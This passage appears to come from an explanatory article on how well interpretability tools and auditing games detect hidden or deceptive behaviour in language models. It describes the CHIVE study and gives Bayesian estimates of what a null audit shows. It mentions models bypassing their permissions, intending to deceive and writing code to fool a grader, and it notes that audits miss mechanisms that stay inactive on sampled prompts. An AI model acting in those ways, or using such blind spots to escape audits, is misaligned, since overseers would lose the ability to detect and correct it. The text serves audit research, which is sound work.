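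Both claims are positive, but the first reassures readers only if it implies a negative one, that the model would not have bypassed its permissions if it had considered this illegitimate. Reading the activations doesn't test that. The developer would have to change the prompt or the activations so that the model no longer treated the bypass as legitimate, then see whether it still bypassed its permissions. Karvonen and colleagues recommend such experiments, though they note that it is often hard to change only the suspected cause. Without these experiments, they would treat causal claims from these tools as suggestive at most.

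System card investigators often examine a model's activations after it has acted. A representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive, so a tool that detects the first could miss the second. If the tool finds no deception before an action, that is weak evidence that none is planned.

### Interpretability tools that gave no advantage

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three of these tools help explain behaviour. To get cases with known answers, they built an automated pipeline called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each prompt and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a function's misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding error.

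For the evaluation, another AI agent read the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also query the model's activations five times with one of three tools:

- a sparse autoencoder;
- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

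No tool gave the agents better results than the transcript alone. This held for two target models, agents from three model families and a range of settings, including some meant to get the agents to use the tools better.

The researchers had run every edit, so they knew which ones changed the behaviour, and in those cases the prompt contained a real cause to find. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

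The outputs sometimes helped. In the coding case, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. In other cases the output missed the relevant information or misled the agent, which cancelled the gains, so the overall result was null. A developer who could tell in advance which cases a tool would help with might still benefit from it.

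The result also doesn't show that the tools are useless in system cards. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of their cases were simple, such as coding errors and odd choices in short stories, while system cards cover more complicated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Such behaviour might have clearer internal representations. Investigators can also focus on unusually specific outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in this test. Even so, if a tool gives no advantage on simple cases with checkable answers, developers need separate evidence that it works on harder ones.

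Karvonen and colleagues say that most case studies in system cards don't compare what a tool found with what someone found by reading only the transcript. Readers therefore can't tell how much the tool added. This also applies to negative findings. An audit that finds no sign of deception in either the transcript or the tool's output may provide little more evidence than the transcript alone.

### Planted examples as positive controls

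Auditors can estimate how often their methods miss hidden behaviours by planting some and looking for them. In an auditing game, one group fine-tunes a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it. If a method finds most planted behaviours but finds nothing in a new model, that is some evidence that the new model has no behaviour of that kind.

If a method finds all 20 of 20 planted behaviours, its true detection rate for similar cases could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

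It is much harder to establish whether natural cases resemble fine-tuned ones, because fine-tuning a model on one behaviour may leave a stronger or more concentrated trace than ordinary training does. In the introspection study, for example, the fine-tuned Qwen model reported every alteration, while the original model's yes-or-no answers were at chance. That control showed that the test could detect a very clear report, but not that it could detect a faint one.

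The CHIVE results also suggest caution. Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models, yet none helped with naturally occurring behaviour. The task changed as well as the type of behaviour, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference. Auditors in the games tried to discover what a model had learned, whereas the agents in this study had to predict the effect of a particular edit. The tools might also have failed at this prediction task with planted behaviours, or they might have helped agents discover natural ones.

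A calculation shows how much the similarity matters. Suppose that a method finds 90% of hidden mechanisms that resemble the planted ones but only 10% of the others. If r is the probability that a natural mechanism resembles the planted ones, its overall detection rate is

s = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r)

Suppose also that auditors begin with a probability of 0.20 that the model has a hidden mechanism, and that the method raises a false alarm in 5% of models without one. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives:

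| Probability that a natural mechanism resembles the planted ones | Overall detection rate | Probability of a hidden mechanism after a null |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.19 |

The audit is strong evidence in the first row and very weak evidence in the last. The auditing game provides the 90% but cannot provide r, so planting more behaviours of the same kind would make only the 90% more precise.

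CHIVE suggests a way to estimate detection rates without planting behaviours in a model. It finds behaviours that arose in ordinary training and tests their causes by editing the prompt. Auditors could use these behaviours as natural positive controls, but the controls would include only behaviour that appears in sampled responses and that an AI screener flags as unexpected. They would miss any mechanism that stays inactive on every sampled prompt, which is the kind an audit for hidden behaviour most needs to detect.
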